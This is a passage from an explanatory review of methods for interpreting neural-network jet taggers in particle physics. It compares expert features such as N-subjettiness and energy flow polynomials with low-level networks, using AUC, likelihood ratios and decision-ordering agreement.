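Adding the features to the image gives a much larger improvement, from 68 to 16, which is harder to interpret. The features add flavour information, restore the missing momentum and distance, and may also express patterns already in the image in a form that is easier for the network to use. A network given the image and only the non-flavour features would help separate these effects, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report one.

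Adding $\tau_2/\tau_1$ and the number of charged hadrons to the recurrent network left its AUC at 0.975. This could be because the network had already extracted equivalent information from the particles, or because the two features did not help with the jets it was getting wrong, and the AUC does not show which.

Agarwal and colleagues expected N-subjettiness and similar features to capture all the information in the particles' momenta and directions. A network given only momenta and directions should then make almost the same decisions as one given the features. The recurrent network misordered 25 pairs per 1,000, while the dense network using the features without flavour information misordered 43. Their description of the recurrent network indicates that it received only momenta and directions. If so, either the features left something out or the dense network failed to make full use of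 them. However, they write in the paper's introduction that both particle-list networks also received particle types and positions of origin. If that is right, the gap could come from flavour information instead.

Agarwal and colleagues plot a performance curve for the convolutional network that uses a particle list without expert features, but they do not give its AUC in the text. That AUC is the most important number for this network because it would show how much the expert features added. According to their slides, the image network performed worst and the list with all the features performed best, so the AUC for the list alone must lie between 0.932 and 0.995. The improvement from the expert features could therefore be anything from almost none, if that AUC is near 0.995, to very large, if it is near 0.932.

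### The five most relevant features

A network given the particle list and the five most relevant expert features reached an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.995 when it was given the list and all the expert features. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the top features "encompass the primary decision factors" and that analysts could use them to audit a network. They add that these few features would be enough to greatly improve performance.

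The result shows that most of the expert features are unnecessary once a network has the list and the top five. But the network still received the list's 340 numbers per jet, so the result doesn't show that the top five could replace the list. Those numbers include each particle's type and position of origin, so the network could work out several of the omitted features itself.

Agarwal and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would have made the conclusion more convincing. Training a classifier on only the top five features would show how well they perform without the list. Adding the five least relevant features to the list would test the ranking. If that combination also gave an AUC of about 0.994, the list would account for nearly all of the performance, and the ranking would not have picked out especially useful features. The AUC for the list alone is also missing, so readers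 cannot tell how much the top five features improved on it.

The AUCs have no error bars, and the difference between 0.994 and 0.995 may well be within the variation between training runs. That would support the claim that the remaining features add little, but it would also make a small contribution from them hard to detect.

### The gain of 30–40%

Agarwal and colleagues state in their abstract that adding expert features "increased the efficiency of classifiers by as much as 30-40%", but they do not explain in the paper how they calculated this figure. In particle physics, a tagger's efficiency usually means the share of signal jets that it keeps. That share depends on how strict the tagger is, so a gain in efficiency means little unless we also know how much background the tagger lets through.

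A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a network's scores follow a bell curve for each class, with equal widths and means d standard deviations apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{signal kept} = \Phi\big(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-b)\big)$$

where b is the share of background let through and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The image network's AUC of 0.932 gives d = 2.11, and the AUC of 0.984 for the image with all the expert features gives d = 3.03. The gain then varies widely:

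| Background let through | Signal kept, image alone | Signal kept, image and features | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 96% | 21% |
| 5% | 68% | 92% | 35% |
| 1% | 41% | 76% | 84% |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, but the calculation suggests that a gain of 30–40% is plausible for the image network at a moderate setting. A stricter or looser setting could more than double that figure or nearly halve it. The figure is also a best case, since the recurrent network's AUC did not improve. A gain in accuracy does not by itself explain what the original network learned, because it may come from information that network never had.

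### Did the features capture everything?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude by citing the toy problem as a case where expert features capture all of a network's information. For the simulated jets, they write that the raw data sometimes adds information that the features lack, and that combining the two worked best. The AUCs support both statements.

Elsewhere, in discussing the simulated jets, they make the stronger claim that a subset of the expert features can capture the total information in a jet, because the subset's combined relevance exceeds the image's. Higher combined relevance does not show this. If the image scores 1 and three features score 0.5 each, the features have more relevance in total, but the image may still be needed to classify jets that the features cannot distinguish. The AUCs also count against the claim. If all the expert features together perform worse than the features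 plus the image, a subset of them is unlikely to contain everything useful.

In *XAI for ML Jet Taggers*, slides from a May 2021 talk, Agarwal, Hay and colleagues conclude that a set of expert features can replace long particle lists with comparable performance. This is true of the recurrent network, which had an AUC of 0.975, compared with 0.976 for the features alone. It is more doubtful for the particle-list network with 17 quantities per particle. With the top five features added, that network misordered 6 pairs per 1,000, compared with 24 for the features alone.

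Agarwal and colleagues say in their introduction that they will show that the network's decisions are the same as those of a simpler classifier that uses only the expert features, but they report no such classifier, even for the toy jets. A co-author's code repository, laurenhay's *CNNSimple*, lists a notebook for a dense network trained on only the variables that generated the images, but the repository's description gives no result. Such a classifier would almost certainly be accurate, because θ alone separates the classes nearly perfectly. The relevance scores are good evidence that two of the augmented networks relied on z and θ, but they do not show that a classifier with only those features would give each jet the same score as the original image network.

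Agarwal and colleagues also do not report how often any two of their networks agree on simulated jets, but the AUCs set some limits. The image network misorders 68 pairs per 1,000 and the augmented network misorders 16. The two networks disagree on 52 pairs if the image network also gets all 16 of those wrong, and on 84 if they have no mistakes in common. The augmented network, whose ranking is supposed to explain the image network, therefore orders at least one pair in twenty differently.

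For the recurrent network, the AUCs are consistent with anything from complete agreement to disagreement on about 50 pairs per 1,000. Narrowing that range would require comparing both versions' scores for the same jets. Moore and colleagues did this kind of comparison for top-quark jets, between a network trained on images and networks trained on N-subjettiness. Once they included jet mass, the two approaches performed almost identically and their outputs were highly correlated.

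## When can a few expert features be enough?

Expert features contained all the relevant information in the toy jets but not in the simulated ones. Statistics gives an exact condition for when features can replace the raw data, and the toy jets meet it by construction.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that signal jets produce the input x with probability density $p_S(x)$ and background jets with density $p_B(x)$. Their likelihood ratio is

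$$r(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_B(x)}$$

In a sample with equal numbers of each class, a ratio r of 10 means that there are ten signal jets like this one for every background jet like it. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test for deciding between two hypotheses is more powerful than one based on this ratio. So for any fixed share of background let through, a tagger keeps the most signal by accepting the jets with the highest r.

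Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) show in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* that the ideal output of a network trained to tell the classes apart is r/(1 + r), which puts jets in the same order as the likelihood ratio r. Faucett and colleagues can therefore treat a well-trained network as an approximation to the best possible classifier.

Now take a set of expert features e computed from x. The ratio splits into two factors:

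$$r(x) = \frac{p_S(e)}{p_B(e)} \times \frac{p_S(x \mid e)}{p_B(x \mid e)}$$

A classifier that receives only the features can calculate the first factor. The second factor captures any other difference in the data between signal and background jets that have the same feature values. The features are sufficient exactly when the second factor equals 1 for every jet, because r then depends on x only through the features.

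Sufficient features can leave out anything about the jet that varies in the same way in both classes. So whether features are sufficient depends on the task, and features that are sufficient for separating Z bosons from gluons may be useless for separating quarks from gluons.

In principle, one feature is always enough. Cranmer and colleagues prove that replacing x with a single number that always rises with the likelihood ratio r leaves the ratio unchanged. That number could be r itself or the output of a perfectly trained network, but neither would explain anything. The hard part is finding a few sufficient features that physicists already understand.

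The condition also explains how the features used by Agarwal and colleagues could outperform the image on simulated jets without being sufficient. Adding the image to the features still improved performance, so the images apparently differed between signal and background jets with the same feature values.

### Why the toy was an easy test

The two classes of toy jets differ only in z and θ, so the second factor is exactly 1 for these two features. If the program that generates the jets draws z and θ independently, as the description suggests, the ratio is

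$$r = \frac{p_S(z)}{p_B(z)} \times \frac{p_S(\theta)}{p_B(\theta)}$$

We can calculate it from the published parameters. For z, the ratio is a bell curve divided by an exponential:

$$\frac{p_S(z)}{p_B(z)} = \frac{\frac{1}{0.03\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z-0.2}{0.03}\right)^2\right]}{\frac{1}{0.03}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{z}{0.03}\right]}$$

At z = 0.12, the signal and background densities are 0.38 and 0.61, which gives a ratio of about 0.6. On this evidence alone, the jet is slightly more likely to be background. At θ = 0.3, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 4 × 10¹⁰. A jet with both values has a combined ratio of about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ and is almost certainly signal.

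If θ were 0.02 instead, the combined ratio would be about 10⁻⁷. So two jets with the same z can have very different ratios. This means z alone is not sufficient, even though it classifies most jets correctly.

The ratio for θ passes 1 at about θ = 0.12. A tagger that accepted every jet above that value would misclassify about nine of the million toy jets.

The toy is an easy test because Agarwal and colleagues supplied the generator's parameters as expert features. They describe the added features as an "exhaustive list" of the toy's information, so the features were certain to be sufficient before any training. The classes also overlap so little that many other features related to θ would have worked nearly as well. We can use the toy to check whether relevance scores pick out sufficient features that are known to be there, but not to learn whether physicists have such features for real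 jets, where nobody can write down r.

### How many features does a real jet need?

Datta and Larkoski (2017), in *How Much Information is in a Jet?*, looked for an answer by describing jets in increasing detail. They first counted the numbers needed to specify the arrangement of M particles inside a jet. M − 1 numbers give the particles' shares of the momentum, since the shares add up to 1, and 2M − 3 give the angles between them. The total is 3M − 4, which is 2 for two particles, 5 for three and 8 for four. Physicists call the set of all possible arrangements M-body phase space.

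They then chose 3M − 4 N-subjettiness features that, in general, determine all these shares and angles. To get enough features, they used versions of N-subjettiness, written $\tau_N^{(\beta)}$, that raise each particle's distance from its axis to a power β and divide the sum by the jet's transverse momentum alone.

For a jet of two particles with momentum shares z and 1 − z, separated by an angle θ, two of these features are enough:

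$$\tau_1^{(1)} = 2z(1-z)\,\theta, \qquad \tau_1^{(2)} = z(1-z)\,\theta^2$$

With z = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, the two features equal 0.16 and 0.04. Doubling the second and dividing by the first gives θ = 0.5. Squaring the first and dividing by four times the second gives z(1 − z) = 0.16, so z is 0.2 or 0.8, depending on which particle we count first. For four particles, the feature set consists of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ with three powers each and $\tau_3$ with two.

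A real jet contains far more than four particles, but the same features still describe its coarse structure, as though it had only a few. Datta and Larkoski tested how much of that structure a tagger needs. They simulated 7,868,000 jets with transverse momentum above 500 GeV, half from Z bosons and half from light quarks and gluons. They trained the same type of network on jet mass plus the features for two, three, four, five or six particles in turn. For each set of features, they trained the network 25 times and kept the version with the highest AUC.

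Performance improved substantially up to the four-particle set, then levelled off. Mass plus eight N-subjettiness features did as well as mass plus fourteen. Using a larger, redundant set with more values of β made almost no difference. A deeper network and a boosted decision tree (a different kind of classifier) levelled off at the same point. On jets from Herwig, another simulation program, performance levelled off at three or four particles, although that sample was a tenth of the size.

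In *Simultaneous measurements of N-subjettiness observables in jets from gluons and light-flavour quarks*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) repeated this kind of test for W bosons and top quarks and summarised earlier results for other jets.

| Jets to separate | Particles needed | N-subjettiness features |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson decaying to two bottom quarks, from a gluon splitting to two bottom quarks | 3 | 5 |
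| Z or W boson, from light quarks and gluons | 4 | 8 |
| Top quark, from light quarks and gluons | about 5 | 11 |

The W and top results held both for exact simulated particles and after a detailed detector simulation. With the detector included, performance levelled off sooner and lower, because the detector's finite resolution blurs the finer structure.

The pattern in the table makes physical sense because a top quark decays to three quarks rather than two, so its jets need a more detailed description. But the CMS Collaboration notes that jets altered by quark-gluon plasma, the hot matter formed when heavy nuclei collide, need far more detail, partly because soft radiation also contains useful information.

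These studies are strong evidence that more features of the same kind would not help. They are weaker evidence that the features work as well as the raw data, because the studies compare sets of features with each other and not with a network trained on the particles. Performance could level off below the optimum if N-subjettiness leaves out useful information or if the networks fail to extract all the useful information it contains.

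### Energy flow polynomials

Energy flow polynomials are a larger family of features, designed to cover IRC-safe quantities systematically. Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, define one for every graph, where a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Two vertices may have several edges between them. For a graph G with N vertices and a jet with M particles,

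$$\mathrm{EFP}_G = \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_N=1}^{M}\;\Big(\prod_{v=1}^{N} z_{a_v}\Big)\prod_{(v,w)\in G}\theta_{a_v a_w}$$

Here $z_i$ is particle i's share of the jet's transverse momentum and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angular distance between particles i and j. Each vertex stands for a sum over all the particles, and each edge multiplies the terms by a distance.

Take two vertices joined by two edges, which gives

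$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i z_j\,\theta_{ij}^2$$

Suppose the jet has two particles that carry shares of 0.2 and 0.8 and are 0.5 apart. The terms that pair a particle with itself are zero, and the other two are each 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04, so the polynomial equals 0.08. Half of that is approximately the squared jet mass divided by the squared transverse momentum. If the jet's transverse momentum is 500 GeV, its mass is therefore about 500 × √0.04 = 100 GeV.

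The polynomial for three vertices joined in a triangle is always zero for a two-particle jet, because at least two vertices must be assigned to the same particle. For three particles with equal shares, each 0.5 from the others, it equals 6 × (1/3)³ × 0.5³ ≈ 0.028. The polynomial is therefore sensitive to a third subjet, such as the one in a top-quark jet.

Komiske and colleagues show that the whole family is complete, in the sense that a weighted sum of energy flow polynomials can approximate any IRC-safe quantity S as closely as one likes:

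$$S \approx \sum_G s_G\,\mathrm{EFP}_G$$

The argument has three steps:

1. A standard theorem allows one to approximate any continuous function of the particles' energies by a polynomial.
2. IRC safety rules out most of the possible terms. The terms that survive have the form of the sums above, with some function of the particles' directions in place of the product of distances.
3. Expanding that function in powers of the distances between pairs gives the graphs.

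Completeness means the polynomials can approximate the best possible IRC-safe tagger, but it doesn't determine how many are needed. The family is infinite, so anyone using it has to choose a cutoff. There are 102 polynomials with up to five edges, 1,000 with up to seven and 45,231 with up to ten. Komiske and colleagues found that simple weighted sums of the polynomials performed about as well as neural networks on quark-gluon, W and top tagging. Fewer polynomials may be enough in practice, since *Power Counting Energy Flow Polynomials* (2022) reports that the list can be shortened without affecting performance on quark-gluon tagging.

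The guarantee also covers only IRC-safe quantities, so it doesn't apply to the number of particles or to their charges, types or points of origin. The polynomials contain no information about the jet's overall momentum, because each particle's momentum is expressed as a share of the total.

Finally, the family of polynomials is redundant, so different selections can carry the same information. If five of them match a network's performance, another five may match it equally well, so it is risky to interpret either selection as the method the network uses.

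### What has to be true for a short list to work

These results suggest four conditions:

- Specialists know what information separates the classes and have included it in the features.
- The task is narrow, ideally with only two classes that differ in a few ways.
- The classifier that combines the features is flexible enough to calculate r from them.
- There is enough training data for the classifier to learn that calculation, and for the low-level network to be a fair comparison.

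A list of expert features can omit useful information, such as flavour. N-subjettiness and energy flow polynomials describe only momenta and angles, but the bottom quarks from a Z boson also produce particles that originate away from the collision. In an invented example, among jets with a particular set of momenta and angles, 60% of signal jets and 5% of background jets contain such a particle. Finding one multiplies the likelihood ratio by 12, and finding none multiplies it by about 0.4. Features built only from momenta and angles cannot distinguish these two cases. This is consistent with the clear improvement that Agarwal and colleagues got from adding flavour features, although their simulation has no detector and so probably overstates the benefit.

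It is less clear how much taggers lose by ignoring other IRC-unsafe information. *Is infrared-collinear safe information all you need for jet classification?* (2023) describes a classifier that first groups particles into small subjets and drops the softest ones, which makes its input IRC safe. The classifier performed as well as its IRC-unsafe counterpart on the tasks tested. But in the ATLAS comparison, the IRC-safe energy flow network did much worse than the similar particle flow network. The two studies used different tasks and detector simulations. Their IRC-safe networks also had different designs, so the ATLAS gap may partly reflect how the energy flow network combines its inputs.

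### Tasks with many classes

Features need to preserve only one likelihood ratio when there are two classes, but six independent ratios when there are seven. A feature that is useless for telling one pair of classes apart may be essential for another pair.

Lu, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Extreme Jet Substructure*, tried a task of this kind. Their seven classes were jets with one, two, three, four, six or eight subjets, with the four-subjet jets split into those from four bottom quarks and those from four light quarks. They balanced the sample so that jet mass and transverse momentum had nearly the same distribution in every class. They began with jet mass and 135 versions of N-subjettiness, 136 features in all.

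| Input | Jets classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 136 features | 86.90% |
| 31 selected features | 89.11% |
| Particle list, particle flow network | 89.19% |
| 299 features | 89.23% |
| Particle list, transformer | 91.27% |

A transformer is a network that learns which of its inputs to combine with each other. The set of 299 features adds 162 energy flow polynomials and the number of particles to the original 136. Lu and colleagues selected the 31 features by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each feature and adding a penalty that pushed unneeded multipliers towards zero during training.

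A classifier using the 31 features matched the particle flow network and did almost as well as one using all 299, so most of the 299 were redundant. But the transformer was still about two percentage points more accurate. The classifier with 31 features made about 25% more mistakes than the transformer, a difference well outside the statistical uncertainty. Lu and colleagues conclude that the particle list still contains useful information that the features miss. They suggest that more complicated polynomials might narrow the gap, but these required too much computation.

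Different classes also depended on different features. The number of particles and the jet mass were especially important for jets with two subjets, while $\tau_6$ and $\tau_4$ mattered most for jets with eight. The list of 31 features is several times longer than the lists for the two-class tasks above, though it may still be short for seven classes.

### Flexible networks and enough data

Even sufficient features are of little use to a classifier that cannot combine them properly. Recovering θ in the two-particle example required dividing one feature by another, which a weighted sum cannot do. Energy flow polynomials avoid this problem by providing many features in place of a complicated calculation. With only a few features, the classifier has to do more of that calculation itself. Datta and Larkoski's network received only nine numbers for the four-particle set, but its first two layers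 have 10,000 and 1,000 units, with about ten million weights between them. A short list of inputs shows what information a classifier uses, but how it combines them may be as hard to follow as before.

Training data can affect the comparison in either direction. If there is too little, a low-level network may fail to learn patterns that the features already capture, and the features will look sufficient when they are not. *This is SParTA* (2026) presents a transformer for jet tagging that takes 53 jet-level features as input alongside the particles. According to the paper, a sufficiently expressive network could in principle reconstruct these features, but when they are supplied it does not have to learn them.

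The ranking of classifiers can change with more training data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) cites work by Batson and Kahn on separating top-quark jets from those of light quarks and gluons, in which the errors of different classifiers fell at different rates as the training set grew. Lu and colleagues trained on only about 87,000 jets, and a larger sample might widen the transformer's lead. A claim that a few expert features are enough should therefore state how much training data the comparison used.

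### How good are the networks that features have to match?

Unless a low-level network is close to optimal, matching its performance doesn't show that a set of features is sufficient. *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) describes a test of how close current taggers come to the optimum, using a generative model trained to produce artificial jets that resemble simulated ones. The model assigns a known probability to every jet it produces, so the likelihood ratio for these jets is known exactly. On artificial top-quark jets, the best taggers fell well short of the optimum, so features that matched them could still miss a lot of useful information.

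Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*. Using an improved version of the same kind of model, they found an even larger gap, with the apparent optimum rejecting over ten times more background than a leading tagger across a wide range of settings. But a different kind of generative model gave an optimum within a factor of two of the tagger.

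To find out which to believe, they used the second model to produce jets with known likelihood ratios and trained the first model on them. The first model's estimate of the optimum was far above the true optimum, so it had exaggerated the difference between the classes. This is good evidence against the large gap, but only if the second model is realistic enough to serve as the reference.

In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) applied the original approach to other jets. The gap remained sizeable for top quarks but was much smaller for W and Z bosons and for Higgs bosons decaying to gluons, and in some cases it nearly disappeared. They caution that the estimated limit depends on the quality of the generative model.

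For W and Z jets, a transformer may be close to the best performance possible from particles' momenta and directions, and the performance of classifiers that use N-subjettiness features levels off after a few of them. Training both kinds of classifier on the same jets would show whether they perform equally well. Even if they did, the result would not extend to flavour, because the models that Koller and Reyes-González used to estimate the limit included only each particle's momentum and direction.

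## Does equal accuracy mean the same decisions?

Two classifiers can have the same AUC and still order jets differently. Suppose classifier A ranks two signal jets (s1 and s2) and two background jets (b1 and b2) in the order s2, b1, s1, b2, from most to least signal-like, and classifier B ranks them s1, b2, s2, b1. Each classifier places the signal jet above the background jet in three of the four signal-background pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.75.

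| Pair | Classifier A | Classifier B | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and b1 | wrong | right | no |
| s1 and b2 | right | right | yes |
| s2 and b1 | right | right | yes |
| s2 and b2 | right | wrong | no |

Each classifier gets three of the four pairs right, so both have an AUC of 0.75, but they agree on only half the pairs. If A used expert features and B were a low-level network, A would not help explain why B misorders s2 and b2, because A orders them correctly.

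### Measuring agreement

Faucett and colleagues introduced a measure of agreement called average decision ordering (ADO). It is the probability that two classifiers, f and g, put a random signal jet $x_S$ and a random background jet $x_B$ in the same order:

$$\mathrm{ADO}(f,g) = P\Big(\big[f(x_S)-f(x_B)\big]\big[g(x_S)-g(x_B)\big] \ge 0\Big)$$

The product is positive when both classifiers score the signal jet higher or both score it lower, so shared mistakes count as agreement. An ADO of 1 means the classifiers order every pair the same way, 0.5 means their orderings have no consistent relation, and 0 means they order every pair oppositely. Changing the sign of a classifier's output reverses its ordering, so Faucett and colleagues replace any ADO below 0.5 with one minus that value.

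The ADO depends only on the order of the scores. For instance, squaring a classifier's positive scores changes neither its decisions nor the ADO, but it would change an ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

Researchers who study how to copy a model by querying it make a similar distinction. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes matching a model's accuracy from fidelity, which means matching its outputs, including its errors. Functional equivalence is stricter because it requires the same output for every possible input. ADO measures fidelity only for the kinds of jet in the sample.

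ADO and AUC together also reveal how many mistakes two classifiers share. If they misorder shares a and b of all pairs, then

$$\text{share misordered by both} = \frac{a + b - (1 - \mathrm{ADO})}{2}$$

For the four jets, this gives (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5)/2 = 0, which is correct because A and B share no mistakes.

### A search guided by the network

Faucett and colleagues used ADO to look for a short list of features that reproduces a low-level network's decisions. They start with a few features and a large pool of candidates, then repeat four steps:

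1. Train a small dense network on the current features, using the true labels.
2. Find the signal-background pairs that the small network and the low-level network order differently.
3. On those pairs only, measure how often each candidate feature, used by itself, agrees with the low-level network.
4. Add the candidate with the highest agreement to the list.

Suppose B in the example above is the low-level network and A is the small one. They rank s1 and b1 in opposite orders, and also s2 and b2. A candidate that ranks s1 above b1 and b2 above s2 gets a perfect score, even though it repeats B's mistake on the second pair.

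The search never changes the low-level network, so any agreement is with the original network rather than with a retrained substitute like the one Agarwal and colleagues use.

But the low-level network only influences which features go on the list. The small network learns from the true labels, so its training doesn't reward it for repeating the low-level network's mistakes.

### Closing the accuracy gap for W bosons

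Faucett and colleagues tried the search on five million simulated jets, half from W bosons and half from light quarks and gluons. The low-level network was a convolutional network trained on images of 32 by 32 cells. For comparison, they trained a small network on six standard features: jet mass and five ratios, including $\tau_2/\tau_1$, that test for two subjets. They computed the features from the same cells as the image, so the features contained no information, such as flavour, that the image lacked.

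The pool contained 7,545 variants of the energy flow polynomials, in which each particle's momentum share is raised to a power κ and each distance between particles to a power β. A κ of 2 emphasises energetic particles, 0 weights all particles equally and −1 emphasises soft ones. Only κ = 1 gives IRC-safe features.

| Classifier | AUC | Agreement with image network |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard features | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
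| Six standard features and one from the search | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Image network | 0.9531 | 1 |

Adding the seventh feature reduced the accuracy gap to within the uncertainty of about 0.0003. But agreement stayed at 0.971, so the two classifiers still ordered about 3% of pairs differently.

The image network misorders 47 pairs per 1,000. According to the formula for shared mistakes, the six-feature network repeats about 34 of those mistakes and the seven-feature network about 33. The image network and the seven-feature network each get 14 or 15 pairs per 1,000 right that the other gets wrong.

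If the small network's accuracy rises while its agreement with the image network stays the same, half of the net gain must come from pairs that the image network misorders. Among the pairs that account for that gain, the feature that Faucett and colleagues chose for its agreement with the image network therefore moved the small network away from the image network about as often as towards it. The exact split is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

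### Different features, same improvement

The chosen feature is a polynomial whose graph is a triangle with a fourth vertex joined to one corner. It uses the squares of the momentum shares (κ = 2) and the square roots of the distances (β = 1/2). The triangle makes it zero unless the jet has particles in at least three directions, so it responds to departures from a W boson's two-subjet structure, especially among energetic particles. It agreed with the image network on 62.07% of the disputed pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

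The number of particles in the jet came third in the search, with 62.05% agreement. Adding it to the six standard features instead of the winning feature gave an AUC of 0.9525. Particle number ignores both energy and angle, so it has little in common with the winning feature. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the winning feature refines the description of the W boson's two subjets, while particle number refines that of the background because it helps to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets. They caution that the differences in agreement near the top of the list are too small for the exact order to mean much.

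If either feature closes the gap, we can't tell from that which one the image network uses, or whether it uses either. Faucett and colleagues also point out that convolutional networks are formally IRC-safe, although both features are unsafe. The best IRC-safe candidate ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507. They reason that an IRC-safe description of the network would need extremely complicated polynomials, with perhaps as many vertices as the image has pixels. If so, the unsafe features would be compact substitutes for whatever the network computes.

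*Learning to Identify Electrons* (Collado, Howard and colleagues, 2020) found the same ambiguity in separating electrons from jets that resemble them. An image network had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.945 for seven standard features. Depending on which candidates were allowed, the search selected either a sum over pairs of cells that depends on the distance between them or a sum of squared momentum shares that ignores distance. Adding either one to the seven features raised their AUC to 0.970.

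They also added the seven standard features to the image network after its convolutional layers, much as Agarwal and colleagues did. The AUC rose only from 0.972 to 0.973. They took this as a sign that the network had already captured the features' useful information. But they could not tell from this test what else the network was using, so they needed the guided search to find out.

### Starting from mass and momentum

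The six standard features came from years of work on W bosons. To test the search without them, Faucett and colleagues reran it starting with only jet mass and transverse momentum.

| Features added | What the latest feature responds to | AUC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.9119 | 0.926 |
| 1 | energetic particles at small angles | 0.9382 | 0.957 |
| 2 | soft particles at wide angles | 0.9458 | 0.967 |
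| 3 | number of particles | 0.9476 | 0.969 |
| 4 | departures from a single subjet | 0.9487 | 0.971 |
| 5 | soft particles at any angle | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| 6 | departures from three subjets | 0.9523 | 0.973 |
| 7 | soft particles and departures from a single subjet | 0.9528 | 0.974 |

The starting agreement is uncertain because the paper gives 0.926 in a table and 0.915 in the text. Most of the increase in agreement comes from the first two features. After that, accuracy keeps improving, but agreement barely changes.

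The features the search chose also differ from the ones physicists designed. Most of the ratios among the six standard features rely on a three-particle sum that tests directly for two subjets. The search never picked that sum, yet it matched the image network's accuracy with other features. Quark and gluon jets usually have a single subjet, and three of the first four features chosen describe departures from that. IRC-safe information did not appear until the fourth step, perhaps partly because the pool contained four times as many unsafe candidates as safe ones.

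Adding hundreds of features did not remove the disagreement either. A network with mass, momentum and 486 polynomials had an AUC of 0.9535, slightly higher than the image network's, but the two networks still ordered 22 of every 1,000 pairs differently (an agreement of 0.978).

### Does the search explain the network or the task?

If the aim is accuracy, one could choose features using the true labels instead of the low-level network. Faucett and colleagues tried this by taking the pairs that the small network ordered wrongly and adding the feature that ordered most of them correctly. This method did better at the first step, but after seven features its AUC had stalled at about 0.951.

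They explain that some pairs can be ordered correctly only by luck. A few W jets look more like background than some background jets do, and even a classifier based on the exact likelihood ratio gets those pairs wrong. As the small network improves, such pairs make up a growing share of its mistakes, and the search wastes effort on them. A good low-level network also misorders these pairs, so comparing the small network with it keeps most of them out of the search.

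Das, Kasieczka and Shih (*Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, 2022) repeated the label-based search and found that it stalled at an AUC of about 0.952. They then designed another search that also uses only labels. It focuses on ambiguous jets, which the current classifier scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and chooses the feature that makes the whole set most strongly related to the label. This search matched the image network's AUC after eight features and exceeded it with more. The earlier search therefore stalled because of how it used the labels, and a low-level network is not essential for finding good features.

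Das and colleagues also ran their search on top-quark jets, guided once by the true labels and once by LorentzNet, a leading tagger. Both searches chose the same first six features. The researchers attribute this to LorentzNet being so accurate that its outputs are close to the true labels. But if a search would choose the same features without the network, those features are evidence about how top-quark jets differ from other jets, and only indirectly about LorentzNet.

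Collado, Bauer and colleagues (2021) report a similar result in *Learning to Isolate Muons*. They guided one search with a particle flow network and another with an image network, and both searches chose the same first three features from the simpler of two pools. The two networks agreed on 95% of pairs, so this is a mild test, but it suggests that the search finds what good classifiers have in common rather than what is peculiar to one of them.

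A more specific test would compare the small network that uses the finished list of features with two larger networks of equal AUC, only one of which had guided the search. If the small network agreed no better with that one than with the other, the features would describe the task rather than the network that guided the search. *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks* (2026) avoids this ambiguity because it does not claim that its features describe a particular network. For quark and gluon jets, it builds the best classifiers it can from known features, without using the network's outputs or decisions, and treats them as a baseline for what the network has learned beyond those features.

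Wetzel and colleagues distinguish functional interpretation, which describes how a whole network relates inputs to outputs, from mechanistic interpretation, which describes the operations that produce those outputs. Even perfect agreement between two models' decisions can provide only a functional interpretation.

### How much agreement should we expect?

Two accurate classifiers have to agree on most pairs, so an agreement of 0.971 is less remarkable than it sounds. With AUCs of 0.9528 and 0.9531, agreement cannot fall below about 0.906, even if the classifiers never make the same mistake. If their mistakes were independent, it would be about 0.910. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) makes a similar calculation for networks that classify photographs and finds that they agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

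The upper limit is harder to determine. The best possible classifier orders jets by their likelihood ratio r. Take two jets with ratios $r_1$ and $r_2$, and suppose that one is signal and the other background. The probability that the first is the signal jet is

$$\frac{r_1}{r_1 + r_2}$$

Suppose a pair contains one signal example and one background example, and each has a signal-to-background likelihood ratio. If the ratios are 10 and 0.1, the example with the higher ratio is the signal 99% of the time, and any good tagger will order the pair the same way. If they are 2.1 and 2.0, the figure is 51%, so choosing the other order barely lowers a tagger's AUC. Good taggers can therefore disagree on many near-ties and still have almost the same AUC.

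If one of two classifiers were optimal, the other could match its AUC only by ordering every pair the same way, apart from exact ties. So if two classifiers have equal AUCs but disagree on more than ties, neither is optimal, and combining them might improve on either.

Near-ties are also the pairs where the decision is most likely to change when someone retrains a network from different random weights. The most agreement we can expect is therefore the agreement between two trainings of the same network, which Faucett and colleagues do not report for their image network. If two trainings agreed on 97% of pairs, the seven-feature network would already match the image network as well as a retrained copy would. If they agreed on 99.5%, most of the remaining disagreement would reflect a real difference between the seven-feature network and the image network.

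Results from other fields suggest that the ceiling on agreement can be well below 1. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that image classifiers with about 90% accuracy agreed on 93.4% of test images when only the random elements of training differed. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of training examples, agreement did not reach 100%. These figures count matching labels rather than matching pairs, so they do not transfer directly to jets.

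Small differences in AUC can also change with retraining. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation $Z'\to t\bar{t}$ Search* (2026) reports results for six top-quark taggers, each trained three times. The gap between the transformers and the other taggers was stable, but some taggers within the leading group changed rank.

### Muons, dark matter and anomalies

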